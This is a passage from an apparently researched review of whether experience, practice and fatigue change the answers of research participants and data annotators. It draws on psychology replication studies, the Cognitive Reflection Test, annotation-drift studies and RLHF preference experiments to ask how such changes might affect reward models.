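Psychologists usually report an effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant* reports that the average effect in Chandler and colleagues' tasks fell from $d=0.82$ the first time people took part to $d=0.63$ the second time. The drop was largest among people who saw a different version the second time. The sample needed to detect an effect is proportional to $1/d^2$, so a researcher who unknowingly recruits people who have already done the tasks needs about 70% more participants.

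Memory could explain part of this. Suppose that a share $m$ of participants repeat their first answer and the rest respond afresh. If everyone switches versions, each group's repeaters pull its average towards the other group's, and a difference of $D$ shrinks to

$$(1-2m)\,D$$

With $m=0.1$, the effect falls by a fifth. Repeating an answer changes nothing if everyone sees the same version again, so repetition would explain an extra drop after a switch, but not any drop among people who kept their version. Chandler and colleagues had no direct evidence of the mechanism, and they also suggested practice, further thought about the question and a wish to perform in a certain way as possible explanations.

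In Zwaan and colleagues' experiments, the effects were, if anything, larger on the second occasion, whether or not the materials were new. The researchers had planned to test whether a 25% reduction in the effects fitted the data better than no reduction, but dropped the analysis because the effects had not shrunk. Participants had learned something, since they often responded faster the second time, but the difference between the two kinds of trial remained.

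Zwaan and colleagues point out that each person in their tasks sees both kinds of trial in the same session, so nobody can return for the opposite version, and that the purpose is hard to guess. It seems at least as important that people can think over and revise a considered opinion between sessions, but have much less control over a difference of a few hundredths of a second in how fast they press a button. The two studies differ in all these respects, so they can't show which matters most. Preference labelling is closer to the tasks where effects shrank, because it asks for a considered opinion and annotators know what the labels are for.

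Newer evidence on such tasks is more reassuring. In *Participant Non-Naïveté and Effect Sizes*, a conference poster, Fung, Hauser and Jacobson (2026) varied how much participants knew about 12 judgement and decision tasks. Nine of the tasks still produced the same significant effects as the original experiments. Telling people a study's true purpose did not consistently make the effects larger, although it does in studies of people's feelings. But an effect that shrinks by a quarter can still be statistically significant in a large sample, so these findings are compatible with the 2015 result.

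### The same effect with different answers

Psychologists mostly ask whether an effect still appears in experienced participants, but a reward model learns from how often people choose each option. An effect can persist even when those choice rates change, as Robinson and colleagues found when they compared workers who met the standard eligibility rules with workers who had completed fewer than 50 tasks. One question described a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme certain to save 200 of them and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Other participants read the same outcomes described as deaths, which makes people more willing to gamble.

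| Share choosing the certain programme | Standard sample | Newcomers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outcomes described as lives saved | 77.2% | 60.9% |
| Outcomes described as deaths | 48.1% | 29.5% |
| Effect of the wording | 29 points | 31 points |

The wording had almost the same effect on the standard sample and the newcomers, so a psychologist studying only that effect could use either group. But under both wordings, the standard sample chose the certain programme more often, by 16 to 19 percentage points. A second study about a year later found gaps of 12 and 16 points in the same direction. A reward model trained on the standard sample's choices would learn a stronger preference for certainty than one trained on the newcomers' choices.

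Practice may not be the reason, because the newcomers in the first study were more often Christian (54% against 38% of experienced participants), more often had a postgraduate degree (14% against 8%), and may have differed in other ways that affect their attitude to risk.

Familiarity with the particular question may matter more than general experience. Robinson and colleagues also used the trolley dilemma, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. People are usually far more willing to turn a runaway trolley onto another track than to push a bystander in front of it. In the first study, this difference was 73 points among newcomers and 48 in the standard sample. In the standard sample, 64% of people had seen the dilemma before, compared with 14% of newcomers. Few people in either group had seen the Mount Everest question, and its effect was about equally strong in both. The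 disease problem doesn't fit this pattern, because the standard sample knew it better too but responded to its wording in the same way as newcomers. In the second study, the gap between the groups on the trolley dilemma was also smaller, at 61 points against 48, and no longer statistically significant.

Experienced workers finished in about 12.5 minutes on average in both studies, while newcomers took about 18. Some of this difference must come from familiarity with the format. Experienced workers also passed the attention checks at least as often. In the first study, 81% of them passed all four, compared with 79% of newcomers, and in the second, 91% did, compared with 79%. This may partly be because experienced workers recognise attention checks. Results were less favourable on a personality questionnaire with pairs of opposite statements. In the first study, 12% of the standard sample and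 4% of newcomers answered it no more consistently than random clicking might have done. The difference was smaller in the second study, at 11% against 8%, and the standard sample also had more people with the very highest consistency.

### The dispute over experience and cooperation

Experience is also a tempting explanation when an old result stops appearing. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak published experiments with a game in which four players each receive some money and decide how much to put into a common fund. The experimenters double the fund and divide it equally. If each player starts with 40 cents and player $i$ contributes $c_i$, that player ends up with

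$$40-c_i+\frac{2}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}c_j$$

Each player gets back only half a cent for every cent they contribute, so a player always earns the most by giving nothing. People gave more when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least ten seconds. Rand and colleagues concluded that people's intuitive response is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish.

The effect later weakened on Mechanical Turk and then disappeared. By April 2013, the median American worker in a survey reported having played ten such games. Rand's group proposed that playing these games had changed people's intuitions. In one of the group's experiments, participants contributed more after a writing exercise that encouraged them to trust their intuition than after one that encouraged reflection, but only if they said they had never been in a similar study.

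Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, tested this explanation. After failing to find the effect in several experiments with ordinary Mechanical Turk workers, they repeated the experiment with people who said they were new to such games. The 74 who remained after exclusions gave an average of 19.4 cents under time pressure and 21.7 cents after a delay, the opposite of the predicted difference.

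This result counts against the experience explanation but doesn't rule it out. Based on the averages and spreads that Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester report, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 cents in the opposite direction to 5 cents in the expected one. They also excluded 24 people who broke the time rules. This removed slow deciders from one group and fast ones from the other, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

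Their criticism of how Rand's group measured experience is more persuasive. The measure groups someone who has played once with someone who has played a hundred times, and it ignores how long ago they played and what they learned. Many players may have learned little. In Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's first experiment, only 10% of players could work out the payoff in a simple example, and a generous marking scheme raised that only to 43%.

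A shift in annotators' average labels over several years would be equally hard to interpret, because the first measurement might have been a fluke even if neither the annotators' judgments nor the makeup of the group had changed.

### Memorised answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test

The clearest evidence that a habit can cause mistakes comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together, and the bat costs \$1.00 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the bat would then cost \$1.10 and the pair \$1.20. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, then $x+(x+1.00)=1.10$, so it costs 5 cents.

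Researchers used the Cognitive Reflection Test so often that most Mechanical Turk workers came to know it. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019) cites a 2015 study in which more than 75% of workers had seen it before. People who have seen the test before tend to score higher. In one study of online volunteers and Prolific participants, 74% of those who had seen the bat-and-ball puzzle before solved it, compared with 41% of the others. Robinson and colleagues found average scores of about 2.0 out of 3 in their standard samples, compared with 1.3 and 0.8 among newcomers.

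People may score higher on the bat-and-ball puzzle because they have learned to distrust their first thought, or only because they remember the number 5. To tell these explanations apart, Woike randomly gave 1,966 Mechanical Turk workers one of four versions of the puzzle. On the original version, 43.5% answered correctly. These workers had completed more tasks on the platform than those who answered 10 cents ($d=0.32$ for the logarithm of the number of tasks).

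The second version looks almost the same but has no trick. The bat and ball cost \$1.10 together, the bat costs more than the ball, and the bat costs \$1.00. The ball therefore costs 10 cents, and 83.5% of participants said so. But 13.3% answered 5 cents, the solution to the original puzzle. They were far more experienced than those who answered correctly ($d=0.8$). If the logarithms of the number of completed tasks follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person who answered 5 cents would have completed more tasks than one who answered 10 cents about 71% of the time.

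Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the 5-cent answers, because nothing in the easy version suggests the number 5. When other researchers asked a similarly easy question about a magazine and a banana, 98% of people answered correctly. The people who wrote 5 cents also responded faster on average than those who gave the right answer, as they would if they were recalling a number. Three participants wrote to Woike to point out what they thought was a mistake in the question.

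A third version kept the original puzzle but asked for the price of the bat, which is \$1.05. Only 20.7% gave that answer, while 57% gave a price for the ball, either 5 or 10 cents. These people too tended to respond faster than those who answered about the bat. Most of them gave 10 cents, which is the wrong price for the ball, so they were not all reciting a correct solution. They may have assumed they knew the question and stopped reading before the end.

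The last version used a golden bat and a golden ball that cost \$5,000 together, with the bat costing \$4,000 more than the ball. The 36.6% who correctly answered \$500 must have worked it out or applied a method, since the answer to the original problem was no longer correct. Experience made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on this version.

Woike later asked 1,011 workers how they had learned the original puzzle. Of the 658 who had seen it before, 27.5% said they had memorised the answer and 62.7% a method of calculation. A third of the first group and 41% of the second still gave the wrong answer, 10 cents. Only 5% of those who had seen the puzzle had ever received feedback on their answer, but 86% of these got it right, compared with 53% of the rest. People who had received feedback may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that people learn less from repetition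 alone than from finding out whether they were right.

### Why test scores stayed stable

Several large studies found that repeated exposure did little harm to the Cognitive Reflection Test as a measure of how people differ. According to Woike's review, Stagnaro and colleagues followed more than 3,000 people who had taken the test at least twice, with a median of 221 days between the first and last attempts. The two scores correlated at 0.81, and either score predicted other measures taken on both occasions. Meyer and colleagues found that, among about 14,000 participants, scores rose substantially only for those who remembered the puzzles. Even after several exposures, scores correlated with intelligence tests and the SAT, an American university admissions test.

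Raoelison and De Neys ran a much more intensive experiment and also found that most people did not change. They gave 62 participants 110 problems in a row, including 50 versions of the bat-and-ball puzzle. Thirty-eight got them wrong from start to finish, 14 got them right throughout, and the remaining ten improved.

These results fit with Woike's because a correlation measures whether the same people score highest each time, so it can stay high while the average changes. If everyone solved one more puzzle the second time, the correlation would be 1. In Stagnaro and colleagues' data, 26% of people did better on the last attempt and 10% did worse. Those who improve also tend to be the more reflective ones, which helps preserve the ranking.

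Even the ranking lost some accuracy. Woike gave 700 people both the original test and a version with new numbers. Scores on the new version correlated slightly more strongly with how good people thought they were with numbers (0.30 against 0.24). One puzzle in the original is to work out when a patch of lily pads that doubles every day will cover half of a lake, and the new version changes this to a quarter. Nearly a third of participants answered the new version with an answer that fitted the half-lake question. However, they had just answered that question in the same session, so the mistake does not require months of experience.

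A stable ranking of annotators by carefulness would help a company that buys preference labels decide whom to hire, because annotators who were careful at the start would probably still be more careful than their colleagues a year later. The reward model, however, depends more on the average label than on the ranking.

### How far the results apply to preference labels

The easy bat-and-ball question and the Berlin Wall pair both resemble something the worker has seen many times, but each contains a detail that makes the usual answer wrong. Writing 5 cents is therefore much like choosing the longer response on sight. Participants in these experiments, like professional annotators, also do large numbers of short tasks for money and risk having their work rejected.

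Research participants saw the same puzzle repeatedly, whereas annotators mostly see new pairs. An annotator can't have memorised the answer to a new pair, and could only carry over a rule, such as favouring longer responses. There is less evidence about rules. Woike wrote two new trick questions, and most workers fell for them. Experience still helped, but less than on the familiar puzzles, so the workers had apparently learned a few specific answers and not much general caution. This is some reason to doubt that practice alone makes veteran annotators better at spotting errors, but it is little evidence of whether they acquire bad rules.

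Preference labelling also differs from the puzzles, which each have one solution, so that anyone can tell whether experience has helped. Two annotators can reasonably disagree about which of two explanations is clearer, and if a veteran chooses differently, that may be an improvement. Annotators also receive written instructions, and perhaps more feedback than Woike's participants, only 5% of whom ever learned how they had done.

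Even a direct transfer would have a limited effect on the Berlin Wall pair. Suppose that 13.3% of labels came from people who picked the long response out of habit, while everyone else chose it 40.1% of the time, as newcomers did in the earlier example. The long response would then win

$$0.133+0.867\times 40.1\%=48.1\%$$

of comparisons. The short response would keep a lead of 0.08 in score, down from 0.40. To reverse the ranking, the habit would have to determine about 17% of the labels. The figure of 13.3% comes from a mixed group of workers and a puzzle that had been famous for years, so nobody should treat it as an estimate for annotators.

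Experiments may also misrepresent routine work. Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, studied 1,632 people in Britain who regularly earn money on Prolific, both in an experiment and in a normal week's work. In the experiment, the screen always showed the pay, and participants adjusted their effort when the pay changed. In their normal work, they responded much less to unexpected changes, largely because many had not noticed them. Workers who could accurately recall their earnings behaved much the same in both settings. Annotators who know they are in an experiment might similarly notice errors that they would miss in routine work.

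The same study gives reason to doubt self-reported experience. If workers misremember what they earned in a recent week, their estimates of how many tasks they have ever done, which Woike relied on, are unlikely to be exact. Boyes (2016), in *Brain power*, quotes a similar warning from Chandler and colleagues, who found that self-reports failed to identify everyone who had taken part before, including some people whose behaviour had changed a lot. Clemm von Hohenberg, Ventura and colleagues (2024), in *Survey Professionalism*, avoided the problem by identifying survey-taking from people's web browsing records.

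Much of this evidence also predates chatbots that can solve the puzzles for a worker. Companies that buy preference labels can study experience better than psychologists could, because they can keep a full record of each annotator's work.

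## Studies that follow annotators through repeated work

Some dataset teams have followed annotators from their first labels to their last, or shown them the same items twice, to compare how the same person labels before and after gaining experience. Most of these annotators labelled tweets, dialogues or images rather than comparing AI responses.

### How often people contradict themselves

People can answer the same question differently even when their judgement has stayed the same, so a changed label isn't necessarily a sign of drift. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often this happens with AI responses. Participants from Prolific compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Three days later, ten of the participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier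 choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

Participants repeated 73.9% of their choices when they had first called a response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the gap could be due to chance. Participants could also rate the responses as about the same, so some of the 24 changed answers may have been changes to that rating.

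Suppose that someone chooses the first response with probability $p_0$ on the first occasion and $p_1$ on the second. If the two choices are otherwise independent, the probability of choosing the same response twice is

$$p_0p_1+(1-p_0)(1-p_1)$$

If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are both 0.8, the expected agreement rate is 0.68, so an annotator whose judgement hasn't drifted still contradicts themselves on about a third of pairs. But the rate is also 0.68 if $p_0$ is 1 and $p_1$ is 0.68, which means the annotator's judgement has changed. An agreement rate can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show the direction of the changes. Drift would move most of them the same way, for example from shorter responses to longer ones, while instability produces changes in both directions that roughly cancel. With only 24 changes, at least 18 would have to go the same way for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

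The retest therefore measures instability. Its participants also had little opportunity to drift, since the original task took about half an hour and they returned after three days. This instability does limited harm to a reward model, because if an annotator picks the better response 80% of the time, the model still learns to score that response 1.39 higher.

How consistently people label the same thing again depends heavily on what they are labelling. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports on its author's corrections to grammatical analyses of medieval Latin documents, in which the same formulas recur. When a phrase came up again weeks or months later, the author gave its words the same part of speech 99.3% of the time. Repeated formulas are the easiest text to label consistently, so this figure is an upper limit on consistency across the whole collection.

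Interpretation is less stable. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but named the segments differently. The changes had a pattern: both readings followed much the same sequence of functions but started it one step apart. Each of these studies followed a single person. Still, deciding which of two explanations is clearer seems closer to interpreting a myth than to parsing a Latin formula.

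### Labels before and after a month of practice

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people who labelled AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the other 15 were teachers, parents or adolescents. All 25 chose from 20 techniques, such as flattery, and described in their own words the persuader's intentions, the teenager's reaction and the possible consequences. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. This produced early and late labels from five people for each of 150 dialogues.

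The annotators took an average of 5.86 minutes per dialogue in the last round, down from 6.56 in the first. Their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, and their ratings of their own competence rose by about half a standard deviation ($d=0.57$). On a separate workload questionnaire, however, they rated the work as more demanding and their performance as lower by the end. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who are learning notice more of their own mistakes, but a month of repetitive work could also have worn them out.

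Annotators assigned 1,821 techniques in the first round and 1,816 in the last, but on average they kept only 65% of the original assignments. They kept 74.5% of their "flattery" labels but only 40.8% of those for "liking", a vaguer category. "Liking" became 25% less common and "labeling" 46% more common, and annotators often replaced the first with the second. Random inconsistency would not usually change the totals for individual labels that much, so this looks like drift, though it does not show in the overall number of labels.

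Experts changed what they wrote more than non-experts did. The average number of consequences they listed per dialogue rose from 2.28 at the start to 3.27 at the end, while the non-experts' average rose from 2.45 to 2.51. But experts were more consistent in the techniques they chose.

It is harder to tell whether the labels improved, because the dialogues had no answer key. A longer list of consequences can reflect deeper understanding or a belief that the researchers want long lists. Agreement between annotators provides little evidence either way. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.319 to 0.327, but the change was not statistically significant. Alpha rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the others.

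The study also had no comparison group that labelled the 30 dialogues twice without the work in between. After the first round, everyone attended a session to clear up technical questions. The organisers avoided discussing any particular dialogue, but their answers could still have changed how people labelled.

### Did the later labels train better models?

Markiewicz and colleagues also used the early and late labels to teach AI models to identify the techniques in a dialogue. These were not reward models, but the study is one of the few to test how changes in annotators' labelling affect a model. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a few labelled dialogues in its prompt and fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on the whole set. Each model's score was the number of techniques identified by both the model and the annotators, divided by the number identified by either. For example, if the model outputs "flattery"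 and "liking" and the annotators chose "flattery" and "labeling", the score is 1/3.

| Model | Early labels | Late labels | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek, 3 examples | 0.4523 | 0.4534 | +0.0011 |
| DeepSeek, 10 examples | 0.4874 | 0.4962 | +0.0088 |
| DeepSeek, 30 examples | 0.5214 | 0.5363 | +0.0149 |
| Llama, trained on the set | 0.2684 | 0.2753 | +0.0069 |

Late labels produced higher scores than early labels in every comparison, but the gains were small. Going from 3 to 30 examples raised DeepSeek's score by about 0.08, more than five times the largest gain from using late labels. With 30 examples, the gain from late labels was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs, but with three it was not. In these results, a technique counted as present if at least three of the five annotators named it. When the researchers required only two, the differences between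 early and late labels were no longer significant.

The choice of test labels is a more serious problem. The researchers scored the models against labels that the same 25 people had given to other dialogues during the main phase, after the first week and the clarification session. Models trained on late labels should match the main-phase labels better whether the annotators became more competent in that first week or picked up a shared bad habit and kept it, because a model that has learned a workforce's bias does better on test labels from that workforce.

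The experiment supports the claim that the late labels were more like the main-phase labels. To show that the annotators had become more competent, the researchers would have needed test labels from independent judges. The annotators' labels changed and may have improved, especially among experts, but the model results don't show whether they improved.

### Steady accuracy over nine months

The longest of these studies found very little change in quality. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed nearly nine million pieces of work by Mechanical Turk workers who described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' answers. The description project ran for nine months and the other two for three. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks of a given kind.

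| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' scores typically rose or fell by about three points. The researchers compared each person's first work with the same person's last, so the departure of poor workers can't explain the flat averages. A shift in standards is also unlikely to explain them. A description counted as accurate if most of the workers who checked it judged it true, and when new workers rechecked a sample of 15,000 items six months later, they reached the same majority verdict on 99.3% of them.

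Workers did develop habits. They became faster, and the share of two-word sequences in their descriptions that were unique fell from 82.4% to 78.4%. This hardly affected accuracy because a description can be worded in many ways and still be true. In preference labelling, however, a habit of favouring one kind of response changes the answer itself. Hata and colleagues' results are good evidence that long repetition need not make people careless, but they can't show that people's preferences stay the same.

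### When agreement falls, and when it rises

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that seems to have gone much worse. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate over about ten weeks. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is what random choices would produce, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, this means any two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end.

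Over the same period, the students increasingly gave the same label to several tweets in a row. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear increase for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues call this autopilot. There is a less worrying possibility. If labels follow one another at random and label $j$ has share $s_j$, the average run length is

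$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_j s_j^2}$$

With the proportions in the finished dataset, mostly negative and neutral tweets, this gives about 1.6. Runs also become longer if a student starts to use one label more often. An increase from 1.5 to 1.8 could therefore reflect inattention or a changed view of where "neutral" ends and "negative" begins, the distinction the students disagreed on most.

The time between the three students' labels predicted agreement much better than their speed did. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on tweets where their labels were more than a day apart. Speed does not explain the decline in agreement well, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement stayed high, and agreement dropped most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off.

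This comparison is hard to interpret because long gaps were most common in the late batches, when the students also had tests and deadlines. Three students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been sitting in the same room. The software hid their labels from one another, but if they talked, some of the early agreement came from conversation, and losing that agreement later doesn't mean the labels got worse. Agreement fell, but no student labelled the same tweets twice, so the study can't show whose judgement changed or whether anyone became less accurate.

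Two annotators in an Estonian project agreed more when they rated the same texts a second time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and colleagues (2025) asked three people to rate 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. The correlation between their ratings of these texts rose from below 0.25 to 0.68. Each person's new ratings correlated less with their own old ones, at 0.58 and 0.42, than with the other person's new ratings.

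The two may have come closer to agreement without learning a common standard, because the researchers had chosen 220 of the 250 texts for how much the first ratings differed. Some of those differences must have come from momentary lapses or unusual readings, which are unlikely to recur on the same text. Ratings chosen for being far apart therefore tend to move closer together the second time even if nobody has learned anything, an effect called regression to the mean. The same selection also makes people look less consistent with themselves than they would on ordinary texts.

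A fourth person later rated all the texts, and her ratings of these 250 correlated at only 0.42 and 0.40 with the two returning annotators' new ratings. The returning pair might have converged on a standard that she did not share, but with only one outside rater, the low correlations could equally reflect her own taste.

### Practice and fatigue within a session

Averages can hide large differences between annotators. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each worker's first 100 answers with their last 100 in CIFAR-10H. For this dataset, 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cat or truck. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for only 18 workers, nine of whom had passed the attention checks.

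Three of those 18 workers declined in different ways. One was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch, then recovered completely. A third improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Other workers remained accurate on the same pictures, so the pictures did not cause the declines. Mou and colleagues selected these workers because they had declined, so their records can't be used to estimate how many others improved.

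Trained professionals also do worse work at some hours than at others. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 117,402 reports by junior radiologists, which compared each draft with the final version reviewed by senior staff. The drafts became less similar to the final versions over the working day, with a partial recovery around midday. That recovery was weaker towards the end of the week, which is consistent with tiredness building up over several days. If a weekend's rest reverses the decline, it is not drift, but a company that always collects its labels late on Fridays would have trouble distinguishing the two.

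At the start of a session, practice often outweighs fatigue. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites several earlier studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session, while the time per label dropped quickly and then levelled off. The paper's own analysis of tweets labelled by 44 students suggests that practice helps more on easy items. Labels on easy tweets were more reliable than those on difficult ones, but only after people had labelled some tweets.

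Räbiger and colleagues judged reliability by how well a program trained on some of the labels could predict others. A program can predict labels that follow any consistent rule, including a bad one. If annotators always chose the longer response, their labels would look extremely reliable by this measure.

### Annoyance ratings and the effect of earlier items

The task closest to judging the style of an AI response comes from Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two of the paper's authors read 1,000 passages from research papers, each containing the phrase "rather than", and marked the uses that annoyed them. Their instructions were to go by their reaction and not to work out the reason. In each of two batches, 40 early passages reappeared later without warning.

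The two people gave the same label again 76% and 84% of the time. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none from it. These changes are too few and too balanced to suggest drift, and neither person used "annoying" at a steadily rising rate within a batch.

The annotators' judgments changed more between batches. The second annotator found 5.6% of uses in papers from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The hidden repeats could not detect this change because each one repeated a passage from the same batch. The first annotator's rate for 2026 papers stayed at about 11.5% but rose to 17.9% in a later set of passages, and that annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase.

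Repetition may not have caused the change in the annotators' reactions, because the team analysed the first batch before labelling the second. Thinking about the results and expecting newer papers to be more annoying could have affected those reactions as much as the reading did. Professional annotators can also change their minds between batches, when they receive feedback or new instructions.

A judgement can also depend on the items just before it. One of Gailit and colleagues' annotators said that after several very subjective texts in a row, they became alert to signs of objectivity and so rated the next text as more objective than usual. Gailit and colleagues cite similar order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. Zamaraeva and colleagues found no such effect in their own data. After an especially blatant example of the phrase, the next five passages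 were no more likely to annoy either person. They had only six such examples, though, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

A contrast effect that makes both responses in a pair look worse by the same amount doesn't change which one the annotator prefers, and neither does uniform strictness. But a contrast effect could change the preference if a series of long-winded responses made the annotator impatient with length on the next pair. Presenting pairs in random order spreads such effects evenly, so they mostly add noise.

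Randomising the order of items does not help when the overall mix changes. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some older papers in their second batch because how common a category is in a sample can affect how readily people apply it. Similarly, annotators might start to penalise smaller mistakes once an improved chatbot makes fewer large ones. The change in what they read would then have shifted their standards, even if practice had no effect.

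### Months on the calendar, hours of work

These studies involve less labelling than their length suggests. The Setswana project lasted ten weeks, but at a typical speed of 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, each student did only about 9 to 20 hours of labelling, which a full-time annotator would do in the first week.

| Study | First to last label | Work per person | Change in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
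| Mou and colleagues | One session | 200 pictures | Large declines in under 1% of people |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 3 days | About half an hour, plus the retest | Unstable, drift unknown |
| Markiewicz and colleagues | 4 weeks | About 24 hours | Changed, possibly improved |
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | 10 weeks | About 9–20 hours | Agreement worsened |
| Gailit and colleagues | About 4 months | 1,250 ratings | Changed, improvement unproven |
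| Hata and colleagues | Up to 9 months | Median of 23 hours on descriptions | Accuracy steady, wording more repetitive |

Even Hata and colleagues' data contain few people with long experience. The most active 1% of those who described images, about 27 people, put in an estimated 45 eight-hour days, or about a fifth of a working year. The researchers averaged accuracy over 657 people, including these 27, so a change that appeared only after several weeks of full-time work would barely have affected the result.

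All of these studies could miss a slow drift in preferences. If a habit raised the chance of choosing the longer response by half a percentage point for every week of full-time work, the change would be too small to notice after 24 hours of labelling but would exceed 20 points after a year. Such steady growth is only an assumption, though. The Setswana students gained most of their speed between the first two batches, and if preferences settle as quickly, an annotator could acquire most of a veteran's habits within days.

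## Experiments on people who compare AI responses

An annotator may be able to acquire a new habit in less than a day. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used sessions of about half an hour to teach people rules for choosing between two options. The lessons changed the participants' choices and the reward functions that a program learned from those choices. The options were routes in a simple driving game, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be for chatbots.

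### Teaching people a rule for choosing

In the game, a van crosses a grid towards a destination worth 50 points. Each move along an ordinary road subtracts one point, a coin adds one, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50 and ends the game. After learning these values, participants compared pairs of short routes, mostly three moves long, that began on the same square.

There are two sensible ways to compare such routes. One counts only the points earned along the route, which participants knew as the "score so far". The other adds the points the van could still earn by driving perfectly afterwards, which gives the "biggest possible final score". Suppose the van starts five squares from the destination. One route picks up a coin but ends eight squares away, while the other heads for the destination and stops two squares short. The coin route has the higher score so far (−2 against −3), but the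 direct route has the higher possible final score (46 against 41).

In the main training experiment, ten people on Prolific learned the first rule, ten learned the second and ten learned neither. The trained participants practised calculating the relevant score and labelled 12 practice pairs with feedback. Each group then labelled the same 500 pairs, 50 per person, without feedback. In other experiments, the researchers displayed the relevant score next to each route, moved trained participants to a new space-themed game, or changed only the wording of the question. The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule.

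| What the researchers changed | Rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Displayed the score | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Possible final score | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained participants | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Possible final score | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained them, then changed the game | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Possible final score | 72.9% | 72.6% |
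| Changed the question | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Possible final score | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Training people to use the score so far had a larger effect than training them to use the other rule, partly because untrained people already tended to follow the other rule. Participants could apply a rule without believing in it. Those trained to use the score so far rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for the other rule. Labels can therefore reflect annotators' training more than their own views about which response is better.

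The groups differed in the question they answered as well as in their training. Trained participants answered a more specific question, such as which path had the highest score so far, while the control group said which path they preferred. The researchers also replaced people who failed comprehension checks, which excluded 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 who learned the score so far, but only 1 of 11 who learned the possible final score. The significance tests treated labels as independent observations, although only ten people had supplied each set of labels.

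Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then fitted separate reward functions to each group's labels, assuming that people had followed the rule in question. They tested whether a van that maximised the learned reward would drive almost perfectly. Labels from people trained on the possible final score led to near-perfect driving more often than the control group's labels did. Labels from people trained on the score so far did worse than the control group's, even though they matched the assumed rule much better. This seems to be mainly because there were too few pairs in which only one of the two routes reached the destination. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial labels for such pairs. Consistent annotators can still produce a poor reward function if the pairs they judge leave out something the model needs to learn.

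In the space game, training people on the possible final score did not make their choices match the rule more often, but the reward function learned from their labels was better than the control group's. With ten people per group, the difference might be due to chance.

The two rules differ because a route can be a good or bad start to a longer journey. Annotators who compare two complete chatbot responses mostly do not have to choose between the rules, so the rules matter little for ordinary preference labels. The participants also learned their rule from explicit lessons, whereas a veteran annotator may pick one up gradually from rejected work or a reviewer's comments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments on a more ordinary source of change, in which people altered their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system.

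### Missing a swapped choice

Annotators may not notice when their reasons for choosing change. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people keep track of their choices by secretly swapping some of them for the rejected option, a method called choice blindness. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After 10 of the comparisons, Wu showed them the response they had supposedly chosen on a new page and asked them to justify the choice. Four of those 10 responses were ones the person had rejected.

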